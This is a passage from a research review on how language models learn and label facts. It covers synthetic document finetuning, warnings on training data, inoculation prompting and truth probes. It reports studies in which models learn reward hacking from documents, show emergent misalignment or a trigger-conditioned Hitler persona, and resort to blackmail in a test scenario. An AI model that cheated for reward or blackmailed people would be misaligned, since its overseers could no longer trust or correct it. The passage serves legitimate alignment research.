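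The date is the only cue that changes, but models can be sensitive to dates for other reasons. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff at August 2025, near the models' release, and compared forecasts under different future dates. These forecasts differed much less in most cases. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but its forecasts under true and false dates still differed clearly when the months matched. A model might also treat "today" as the cutoff and ignore the earlier limit. They also ran a version with both dates the same, which the models failed too, but that failure could reflect either knowledge of the future or richer knowledge of the time. The tests don't prove what caused each difference, but they show that accuracy on past data is a poor guide to how these models would forecast with this prompt.

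### A separate model for each year

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove later knowledge either. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, expert readers saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the one that was a genuine passage from 1905–1914. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, the answer from GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 200 period passages 30% of the time, and the answer from the unmodified GPT-4o 10% of the time. Some prompted answers revealed later knowledge by mentioning what was "not yet known" in 1914.

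The only sure way to keep later knowledge out of a model is never to train on it. For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages, sorted by the year a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 can't contain news from 2016. Later facts could also enter through the instruction data if a current model wrote the answers. To prevent this, the researchers had a model turn each year's pages into questions and answers, using only content from the page and a fixed list of function words. A program then checked the result.

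To check the cutoffs, they measured how well each model predicted company news headlines from different quarters. The 2020 model's predictions got steadily worse for headlines after 2020, and the other models showed the same pattern around their own cutoffs. However, the models were not cautious about topics they had no data on. For example, the 2024 model made up an answer when asked about Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025.

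Yan and colleagues also used the models to estimate how much hindsight improves trading results. Each model judged whether a headline was good or bad for a company's share price. Trading on the judgements of models that predated the headlines gave a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20, while using the 2024 model for every year gave 3.65. Some of that difference may come from better training data, since the 2024 model also scored higher on general language tests.

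This approach greatly reduces the models' ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects with four options per question, they scored around 25%, no better than guessing. Each model took about 2,000 hours of processor time to train, and each new cutoff requires training another.

A cutoff doesn't ensure that the model gives the right fact, either. The 2015 model's training data includes pages from the 1990s, so it could still name a former office-holder, just as Llama 2 answered as of 2019. To find out who held an office in 2015, it is usually better to use a larger model and put the year in the question. Fine-tuning makes more sense when many undated questions should all be answered as of the same year. A historical test of forecasting requires assurance that later events don't influence the answer, and neither method provides it. Excluding later text from training does, but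 only to the extent that the text is dated correctly. For facts from after the cutoff, the model needs new information in its prompt or through further training such as SDF.

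## Labels that say a text is false, fictional or reliable

Dhingra and colleagues put the year in front of every training text, which helped their model keep the facts of 2014 apart from those of 2018. Their test questions also named a year, so the model could use the date when it answered as well as when it learned. Heading documents with "the following is false" might similarly let a model learn what they say without treating it as true, but this label can affect the model only during training, because a user who asks how hot an oven should be doesn't include it in the question.

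### Warnings on training documents

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document about a claim, trained the model on the documents, and then questioned it without the warning. The short warning described the text as a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer one added a summary of the false universe context and pointed out which parts were untrue. For the cake claim, it would list the 450°F oven, the frozen butter and the other false details.

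Both warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, but neither had much effect on more plausible claims. A more conspicuous warning, which called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", did no better on the plausible claims. The pattern was the same when the researchers trained the model on chats and put the warning at the start of the user's message or the reply. Yet the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

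The researchers asked the original Llama 3.3 70B to rate how machine-written 40 of the training documents looked. For most claims, it rated documents without a warning as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with one, but training on them still changed its answers. After training, models rated documents about the claim they were trained on as more realistic than before, and in some cases as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model's rating of a document is therefore a poor guide to what the model will learn from it.

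The warnings may have had no effect on plausible claims partly because the model was trained on so many documents. Most plausible claims need fewer than the usual 40,000, so a warning that halved what the model learned from each document might not change the final score. Egregious claims keep gaining from extra documents, so a weaker effect per document would show in their scores, and the warnings did change those scores. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 to 5,000 documents would show whether the warnings have no effect on learning or the model usually sees enough documents to overcome them.

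### An instruction to pretend

Calling the claims false in a system prompt and telling the model to pretend they were true did stop it from adopting them. Slocum and colleagues trained on chats whose system prompt gave the universe context, called it false, and told the model "you must pretend as if these facts are true". When they removed the system prompt for testing, the model no longer accepted the claims in any class. A similar instruction at the top of documents worked less well. It prevented belief in egregious claims but did not completely prevent belief in the other classes. It also substantially lowered scores when the model compared full descriptions of the false and real worlds.

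Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction shifts the model into a role, and that training then changes how it plays the role but not its ordinary answers. This fits their prompting experiment, in which a model told to pretend mostly dropped the false answers when told to scrutinise its reasoning. With the instruction in its context, the model can already produce the false answers without giving up the true ones, so training on the false answers adds little.

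However, part of the effect could come from the position of the label. In the chats, the warning was in the user's message or the reply, while the instruction to pretend was in the system prompt. Chat models have learned from earlier fine-tuning that a system prompt governs the replies below it, and that a different system prompt calls for different replies. They have no such convention for the first line of a document. Researchers could test whether position matters by putting the plain warning in the system prompt and the instruction to pretend in the user's message.

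### Why a warning might have so little effect

One hypothesis starts from the loss, which the model can lower without connecting the label to the claim in any way that affects later answers. Suppose d is a labelled document and q is a later question without the label. For a small step of plain gradient descent on d, the change in the log-probability of the false answer a is approximately

Δ log p(a | q) ≈ η g_q · g_d = η |g_q| |g_d| cos φ

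Here η is the learning rate, g_d is the gradient that makes the document more probable, g_q is the gradient that makes the false answer more probable, and φ is the angle between the two gradients. For a given question and learning rate, a label can reduce how much training on the document raises the probability of the false answer only by making g_d smaller or by increasing φ.

The size of g_d depends on how surprising the document is. For a single token with probability p, training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the model gives "450" a probability of 2% without a label. A warning that the text is false might raise this to 5%, because false texts contain odd numbers more often, and 1 − p would fall only from 0.98 to 0.95. An instruction to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F might raise the probability to 90%, and 1 − p would fall to 0.10. These figures are invented,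 but they illustrate how a warning can be clear and still barely change what the model learns. The larger reduction, which occurs when the context makes the token predictable, is the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues observed when they left a news item in front of the questions about it.

The longer warning is a problem for this account because it summarised the false claim, which should also have made the claim's words easy to predict, yet models still came to treat the plausible claims as true. The summary itself may have counted towards the loss, and if so, the model could have learned the claim from the warning. Masking the warning in the loss would test this.

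Researchers could test other predictions of the hypothesis. If the weights store the claim without its label, the trained model should give the false answer about as often whether or not the warning accompanies the question. If they store it as a claim found in labelled documents, the false answer should be more common when the prompt asks the model to continue a document with that label. Researchers could also compute g_q · g_d before any training, with and without the label, and check whether it predicts which labels reduce belief. However, the formula covers only one training step, and both directions could change over thousands of steps.

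### Tags that get their meaning from training

The best evidence that a label can affect learning comes from tags that have no meaning at first. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) describes fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters on short "definitions", each linking a made-up alias to a famous person. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. The table shows how the two stages work, with invented strings for some tags and aliases.

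| Stage | Tag | Definition | Questions and answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| First | Unreliable | plodfu abc Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
| Second | Reliable | qwerty bgn Darwin | None |
| Second | Unreliable | plodfu mvt Curie | None |

In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag helped the model predict the answers to questions about the alias they defined. Definitions with the unreliable tag didn't, because the answers were wrong for the person named. The second stage contained only new definitions, so nothing in its training data rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, for example what bgn did, the model's answers matched the definition more often if it had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20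 runs with different random strings.

Training losses were almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce them equally well, but it used them to different extents when answering other questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They found it in several model families, and it was stronger in larger models. The tag made no difference when it predicted reliability no better than chance. When it was right for 95% of definitions, it influenced the model more than a particular definition's fit with its answers did.

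The mechanism they favour corresponds to cos φ in the formula above. Before the second stage, they compared the gradients of new definitions with those of questions about the same aliases. The gradients were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. The effect also weakened with larger training batches, as they expected from this explanation, but larger batches reduced performance on everything else too.

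The model apparently didn't need to retain the tag to be affected by it. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify from the model's activations which tag an alias's definition had carried. The probe failed when the tag came first in the definition, although the tag had affected learning. It succeeded when the alias came first and the tag second. The model may not connect a warning at the top of a document with a subject that comes up only later, so repeating the warning after each mention of the subject might work better.

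The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. This result complicates the idea that the model learned to trust a source. The data are better evidence of a difference between the two trained tags than of a benefit from the reliable one.

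The true facts that Sutradhar and Roger put in some of their tags guard against the same kind of learning.

### Sources that look credible

If models learn which sources to trust, they should already have learned in pre-training to learn more from a well-known institution than from an unknown one. Slocum and colleagues tested this by having Claude revise their finished documents in four ways. In one version, Claude replaced every fictional person and institution with a real and respected one. In another it used believable fictional ones, and in a third it removed all names and affiliations. These changes did not affect how firmly the model accepted the claims.

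The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, which lowered the model's belief on some tests. The drop was largest when the model compared descriptions of the false and real worlds, which are written in technical language. The model may have trusted the plainer documents less, but they also resembled the test less and were often more generic.

The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues as a reason to expect models to learn differently from real and fabricated documents. A commenter replies that Slocum and colleagues' results supersede that evidence. The post's author answers that both experiments were tiny compared with alignment pretraining, which adds synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the pre-training data. Alignment pretraining uses about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, compared with 20 million in Slocum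 and colleagues' experiments and perhaps 2 million in Krasheninnikov and colleagues'.

The two experiments also differ greatly in how much text the model saw about each claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model saw one short definition of each new alias, repeated ten times, whereas Slocum and colleagues' model saw tens of thousands of documents about a single claim. That many documents could easily overwhelm a small preference for one source, which would be easy to detect with a single short definition. The documents also supported one another whatever institution they named, so the name did not help the model predict the rest of the text. In the first stage of the tag experiment, by contrast, the tag was the only advance sign of whether a definition would be useful. The two results are compatible if models respond to signs of reliability mainly when they have little other information.

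### Asking for a behaviour to stop it spreading

Inoculation prompting also depends on a label in the training data, but the label requests an unwanted behaviour instead of warning about it. One example is Jose and Stastny's short reassuring prompt, which told the model that cheating was acceptable. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

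The method also works on broader traits. A model trained to write insecure code can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this, though the model still learned to write insecure code. The prompt worked only if it described the trait. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not its hidden errors had no effect, and neither did a meaningless string.

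Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on cheating in code, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. They measured how strongly each candidate prompt drew out the behaviour before training, and how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both flattery and cheating by the model Mixtral.

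These correlations fit the idea, which Tan and colleagues also propose, that a label works by making the training text less surprising to the model. This would explain why "this is false" fails, since it describes the claim without making the model much more likely to write it. However, none of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried on the base model Qwen 2 7B made it cheat before training, and some still worked well as inoculations. Small changes in wording also had effects that are hard to predict. For flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

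Inoculation seems to tie a behaviour partly to the context it was trained in, without removing it. One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used training data that would otherwise lead models to identify as Adolf Hitler, and added an inoculation prompt telling them to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have done. The inoculated models never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Without a system prompt, they gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, against 11% for models trained without inoculation, but some other prompts raised the inoculated models' rate to 13%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts which bring back more of the behaviour produce activations more similar to those from the inoculation prompt.

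It is uncertain how far this carries over from behaviours to facts. Sutradhar and Roger's tags provide some evidence that it does. At the lowest learning rate, the tags kept the false training facts out of answers without a tag, although they didn't label those facts as false. However, only a few hundred documents supported each fact. One could test the hypothesis on the cake claim by replacing the warning with a request to write an article in which 450°F is the right temperature. If the hypothesis is correct, the request should reduce belief more than the warning does, even though the request doesn't indicate whether the claim is true.

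### Learned tags and plain words

A random tag has no meaning until researchers teach the model one, so they can choose exactly what it stands for. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used these two sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, while "You are Alice" was noticeably weaker than an explicit request for capitals.

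O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach a model what a tag means. They added a "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a base model with 120 billion parameters, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of text describing AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave normally outside it. After teaching the model to chat, they fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice under a system prompt containing the token. The table shows average rates of misaligned answers when the prompt no longer contained the token.

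| Preparation before the harmful advice | Similar questions | Other tests of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents explaining the quarantine token | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| No such documents, but the same system prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The comparison suggests that the earlier documents gave the tag its effect, but the second model also differed in reading the tag as several ordinary tokens. A plain-language request for harmful advice reduced misalignment on similar questions more than the learned tag did, and it did not need the 300 million tokens of preparation. The tag's results did not reliably carry over to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts resembling the training prompt also brought back some of the misalignment, even without the tag.

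In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias when the tag was "is" than when it was "is not", but no better at answering questions about that person, such as their country. The ordinary words therefore affected what the model learned, but less broadly than the trained tags did.

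Plain-language labels may work better when they resemble text from the model's pre-training data. In informal fine-tuning runs described on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that stating that a document was false had little effect on whether models believed it. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's rebuttal of roughly the same length, reduced belief significantly. Novels and rebuttals are common on the web, where other texts treat the novels as fiction and the rebutted claims as disputed. Few real documents begin with a statement that they are false and then present their claims as true.

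Zhang and Sun (2026) propose disclaimers to stop models from learning from text that its owners want to protect. They design the disclaimers to trigger the safety behaviour a model has already learned (its alignment), and report that this prevents effective learning. Like the instruction to pretend, the label triggers an existing response rather than just describing the text.

### Testing a fiction label

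A model's earlier knowledge also affects how much it learns from claims such as the 450°F oven, so they are not ideal for testing a fiction label. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using documents about 100 invented events, each described in several styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. The researchers fine-tuned base models on mixtures of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text, then asked multiple-choice questions that a strong model couldn't answer without the documents.

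Training raised accuracy, and larger models gained more. Structured outlines of the events helped least, even though the model had almost memorised them. The main experiments do not test labels, because nothing in the documents marks them as fictional. They do show that a model can learn the contents of realistic text about things that never happened.

An experiment on labels would need an extra control, because a label could appear to reduce learning just by changing the style of the documents. Accuracy rose even on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, though by slightly less than on questions about the events they had included. Some of the gain must therefore have come from the documents' general style or from overlap between events.

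To test a label, researchers could train one model on half the events as short stories by a named author and the other half as news reports, then swap the halves for a second model. A third model would see an irrelevant line of the same length instead of the labels, and some events would be left out of training. If the fiction label affects what the model learns, the model should answer unlabelled questions less accurately about the stories than about the news, and its accuracy on the stories should be closer to its accuracy on the omitted events. The researchers should also ask the same questions with "in the story" added. If the model then does as well on the stories as on the news, it has learned their contents but tied them to the fiction label. If it does poorly with and without the added phrase, the label has stopped it from learning the contents.

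## Whether a changed answer reflects a changed belief

A model can learn the contents of a short story and answer questions about them without treating the events as real. It might learn a false claim about ovens in the same way. Its answers alone can't rule this out, even if it still gives them after debate and self-scrutiny, because training can also teach a model to stand by an answer. Some researchers have therefore examined the model's activations while it reads the claim, checked whether its related statements change too, and observed what it does when nobody asks about the claim.

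### Truth probes

A truth probe estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers run statements that they know to be true or false through the model and record the activations at the last token of each, a long list of numbers h. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a new statement lies along it. The model itself doesn't change.

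Slocum and colleagues trained probes of this kind on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. They used 200 true and false answers to questions built from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and checked that the probes also worked on other simple statements. For each question about an implanted claim, they then made one statement with the false answer and one with the true answer. The claim passed only if the probe got both wrong, for example by classifying 450°F as true and 350°F as false. A probe that labeled statements at random would do this a quarter of the time, and one that labeled every statement true would never do it.

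Both prompting and SDF scored high on this test, except on egregious claims. This doesn't fit well with the view that prompting is shallow. Slocum and colleagues write in their introduction that prompted claims have internal representations distinct from those of genuine knowledge, but this probe classified most prompted claims as true, even though prompted models often abandoned them when challenged.

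The probe may not be measuring belief. The activations for a statement depend on all the text before it, including a system prompt that says cakes bake at 450°F. The DBpedia statements didn't distinguish "true" from "true according to this conversation" or "what the model would say if asked", so the probe could have learned any of the three. If it learned one of the last two, it would classify a prompted claim as true until someone disputed the claim. Researchers could check this by applying the probe to a model told to pretend, and again after each turn of a debate. If the probe classifies the pretended claim as true, or its reading falls as soon as the model concedes, it adds little information beyond the model's stated answers.

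For an SDF model, a high reading establishes that the change comes from the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the claim. It also shows that the change is present less than halfway through the network, so training has altered more than the last step of choosing words.

### A stricter probe

A claim can resemble true statements along one direction and still differ from them along another. Slocum and colleagues therefore searched for any single direction that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Without the implanted true facts, a probe could succeed just by detecting which subjects had appeared in the synthetic documents.

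These adversarial probes detected most of the false claims implanted by each method. The exceptions were all the SDF claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. So this stricter test favours SDF over prompting only for the most plausible claims. SDF models usually stood by the subtle claims, such as the one about Roman concrete, when users challenged them, but the probe still detected those claims.

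Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. To see what one adversarial probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Some features concerned truth and falsity, as expected. Others tracked how normal or conventional a text was, and these pushed the probe towards "true". The synthetic documents use words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have picked up the documents' tone. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models also often named the implanted claim. This isn't evidence of disbelief, because people can hold an opinion and know that it is unusual.

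A third group of features responded to hypothetical scenarios and pushed the probe's output towards "false". This effect is harder to attribute to style, because treating a claim as hypothetical is one way of not believing it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may represent implanted facts somewhat like hypotheticals, but they didn't test whether these features affect its answers.

Training on a narrow subject also leaves traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to truth. Slocum and colleagues compared a small Qwen model's activations on 2,000 passages of ordinary web text before and after SDF. They averaged the differences and decoded the result into words. Many of the words concerned the implanted subject, although the passages did not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or mixing in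 unrelated text weakens these traces, but also affects how much the model agrees with the claim. It may therefore be hard to remove the traces while preserving that agreement.

Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF might use such traces to infer which of its facts are false. An implanted claim that a linear probe fails to distinguish from real knowledge might also still differ from it in a way that no single direction captures. The 8-billion-parameter model had 40 facts implanted at once, whereas the 70-billion-parameter models in the behavioural tests had one each, so the two sets of results may not match claim for claim.

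### The Jacobian lens

A probe needs labelled examples of truth and falsehood. The Jacobian lens needs none, because it translates activations into words that the model is disposed to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced it, starts from a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and calculates how this would alter the final layer at the same position and every later one. Averaging these effects over many positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix for each layer:

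J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens reads an activation by multiplying it by J_ℓ and passing the result through the model's normal output step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to a middle layer, as if all layers encoded information in the same way. The Jacobian lens corrects for differences between layers, but it can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

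Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to look for unspoken disbelief. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list has 15 English and 35 Chinese terms, because Qwen's activations decode into both languages. The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B, after the model has read the whole fact tag but before it reads the user's question.

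| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, not seen in training | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The SDF results are more convincing. Models that show no sign of rejecting their own false fact still react to other false facts, so training has not simply removed words like "false" from their activations. Prompt-conditioned SDF lacks this contrast because the model doesn't react to any tagged facts. It also reacts less to false statements outside the tag. When Sutradhar and Roger put a set of simple falsehoods in a plain system prompt, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models. Inside the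 tag, it was 1.46 for the original model and at most 0.01 for the trained models.

The low counts may simply reflect what the model has learned to say, rather than a change in what it believes. Sutradhar and Roger edited the training documents to remove hedging and any allusion to the true fact. Training on almost half a million such documents, each preceded by a tag, makes "false" improbable after a tag, and the lens measures the model's disposition to say such words. The researchers ruled out the possibility that fine-tuning had moved the relevant information to where the original lens couldn't find it, by fitting a new lens to each trained model and getting the same result. However, a new lens also detects only what the model is disposed to say.

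A low count is weak evidence that a model firmly holds a fact. If a low count meant acceptance, the facts with the lowest counts should survive objections best. In the prompt-conditioned model there was no such relationship (rank correlation 0.03, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.26). After reinforcement learning, the correlation was moderate (−0.37). Neither model showed much sign of rejecting the tagged facts, yet each still asserted them after two objections only about half the time. A high count would be more informative, because if "false" scores high while the model is asserting a fact, the model has probably not accepted it.

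### Telling real things from invented ones

If SDF changed only one belief, a model trained on a false claim should be as good as before at recognising other inventions. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with prompts such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is", where orrenite is a mineral they had made up. From the probabilities of the next word, they calculated

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

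for each name e. Each of 24 invented names had a real counterpart of the same type, in this case the mineral olivine. A second set paired well-known fictional names with real ones, for example Hogwarts with Eton College. The separation is the average p(e) for the real names minus the average for the fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

| Model | p(e) for invented names | Separation, invented names | p(e) for known fiction | Separation, known fiction |
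|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| SDF on one fact (average of 25 models) | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.009 | 0.985 |

None of the models lost confidence in real things. Almost all the damage from SDF on a single fact is that the model becomes more likely to accept unfamiliar names. This may be because the training documents often support a claim with fictional experts and institutes. Whatever the cause, SDF teaches some general readiness to accept unfamiliar things, which could explain part of a model's agreement with the implanted claim. It can't explain all of it, because the lens shows that SDF models still react to false facts they weren't trained on.

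Prompt-conditioned SDF largely avoids the damage, but the comparison doesn't show why. Its training data includes ordinary requests with the original model's answers, which may protect the model as much as the tag does. Adding the same requests and answers to single-fact SDF would test whether they protect the model without the tag. The test also uses prompts with no tag, so it measures side effects on ordinary use rather than whether the model believes a tagged fact.

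### Neighbouring beliefs

Someone who comes to believe a claim usually revises other opinions to fit. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, describes a test of this in two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its author trained separate copies of each model on one of three egregious claims: the false baking advice, that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, and that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is. For each claim, the author had a language model write 20 statements that the claim should make more likely but not certain, along with their negations, and then checked them by hand. For example, the discovery of a dwarf planet makes it a little more likely that schools have updated their science curricula.

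The author trained a mass-mean probe on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Its weights w are the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. The table gives the average probability of truth before and after SDF.

| Claim | Model | The claim | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
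| Baking advice | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Variable mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Variable mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the smaller model, the consequences of all three claims became more probable. In the larger model, this happened clearly only for mathematics. The smaller model's result is weak evidence that it inferred the consequences from the claims, because the probabilities of unrelated control statements also changed. In the larger model, those probabilities mostly stayed the same.

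The probabilities also call for caution, since they show the direction of a shift more reliably than its size. Before any training, the probe gave the claim about mathematics a 68% probability in the 3B model, which would probably not defend that claim in conversation. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should also add up to 1, but for baking in the 8B model the averages add up to 0.87 before SDF and 0.80 after.

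The post also reports that statements with extreme starting probabilities moved most, and concludes that confident beliefs are not stable. Measurement noise alone would produce some of this pattern, since an unusually high first reading tends to be followed by a lower one. But the control statements showed no such trend, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

Training on false claims also made the probe worse at separating plainly true statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China, from plainly false ones. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average probabilities for the two groups fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two control datasets, of travel bookings and helpful conversations, left the gap at 0.88 and 0.89. The author attributes the drop to the falsehood of the claims, but a third control dataset, of correct mathematics problems, also lowered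 the gap, to 0.75, so training on unusual text may be enough to cause the drop.

These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose SDF models used implanted claims to answer questions about causes and make rough estimates, but the tasks differ. A model answering a question about bakery safety can use the claim while writing out several steps, whereas the probe test uses one short statement with no reasoning. Some of the forum post's consequences are also so loosely connected to the claim that a reasonable person who believed it would barely revise their view of them. The probe test would be stronger if people first estimated how much the claim should change belief in each statement.

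### Conduct

The most practical question is whether an implanted claim changes what a model does. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright et al., 2025) tested this with claims about the model itself. One set of documents described a fictional Claude that always cheats for reward when it can, and the other described training environments too secure to cheat in and a Claude that never cheats. Neither set contained a demonstration of cheating. The researchers trained several of Anthropic's pre-trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that could elicit cheating, such as writing a glowing technical review of a phone from its specifications.

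In the largest model, the rate of cheating was 4.7% before training, 9.1% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude and 3.5% after training on those about an honest one. In a version of Claude Haiku, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. One of the models did not cheat more after the first set, and the smallest did not cheat less after the second. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the topic can't explain the opposite effects.

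One detail suggests that the models drew on the content of the documents. Some documents about an honest Claude argue that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. The largest model trained on the honest-Claude documents mentioned maximising reward in its reasoning more often than before (2.2% of the time, up from 0.5%), yet it cheated less. A crude association between reward and cheating would have made both rates rise or fall together.

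Even so, these effects are weak evidence of belief in the ordinary sense. A model that produces Claude's replies and has learned that Claude cheats can cheat just by continuing the pattern. Accepting a claim about one's own character is nearly the same as acting on it, whereas for most facts these are separate steps. The effects also shrank considerably after realistic chat training, and the already rare attempts to overwrite the tests in programming tasks nearly disappeared.

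*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) compares models fine-tuned on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views with models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The conversations had less effect on questions further from politics, but they still changed the models' behaviour on a task that measures gender bias. The documents changed the models' sentiment on direct questions about the subject, but not on loosely related questions or practical tasks.

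*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, supports the first of these results. They trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics with a left- or right-wing slant, and its answers shifted the same way on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. The training data didn't cover those subjects, so the model can't have learned new facts about them. It more likely learned what sort of person would give the answers it was trained on.

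The documents' lack of effect on practical tasks is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' results, because their tasks called for the implanted fact. A program for a smart oven needs a temperature, and a model that has learned 450°F can supply that. Hu and colleagues' tasks similarly gave models a chance to do exactly what the documents described. Facts about factory farming rarely determine how to complete a task. A model could accept all of them and still act as before, because its actions also depend on its goals. In Apollo Research's experience with SDF, models recalled a fact but didn't use it unless the task cued it strongly, which fits this explanation.

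The format of the data probably matters less than its content. When Slocum and colleagues implanted factual claims with synthetic chats, training on both sides of the conversation, the chats worked only as well as documents. The ICML study used different topics for its two methods, so its results don't separate the effect of format from that of content. A direct comparison would use four datasets of equal size on one topic, such as factory farming: chats that state facts, chats that express opinions, documents that state facts, and documents that express opinions. If opinions change behaviour in both formats and facts change it in neither, the documents failed because they taught facts.

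A prompt may also change a model's behavior because the model is obeying it, without any change in belief. In their blackmail test, Sutradhar and Roger also gave the trained 27-billion-parameter model the goal of putting results before ethics. The model resorted to blackmail in 11 of 60 runs without this goal, in 23 when the ordinary system prompt gave the goal as an instruction, and in 14 when the fact tag presented it as a statement about the assistant. They do not claim that the model believes tagged statements about its own situation, because it might only be going along with them.

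### What would count against belief

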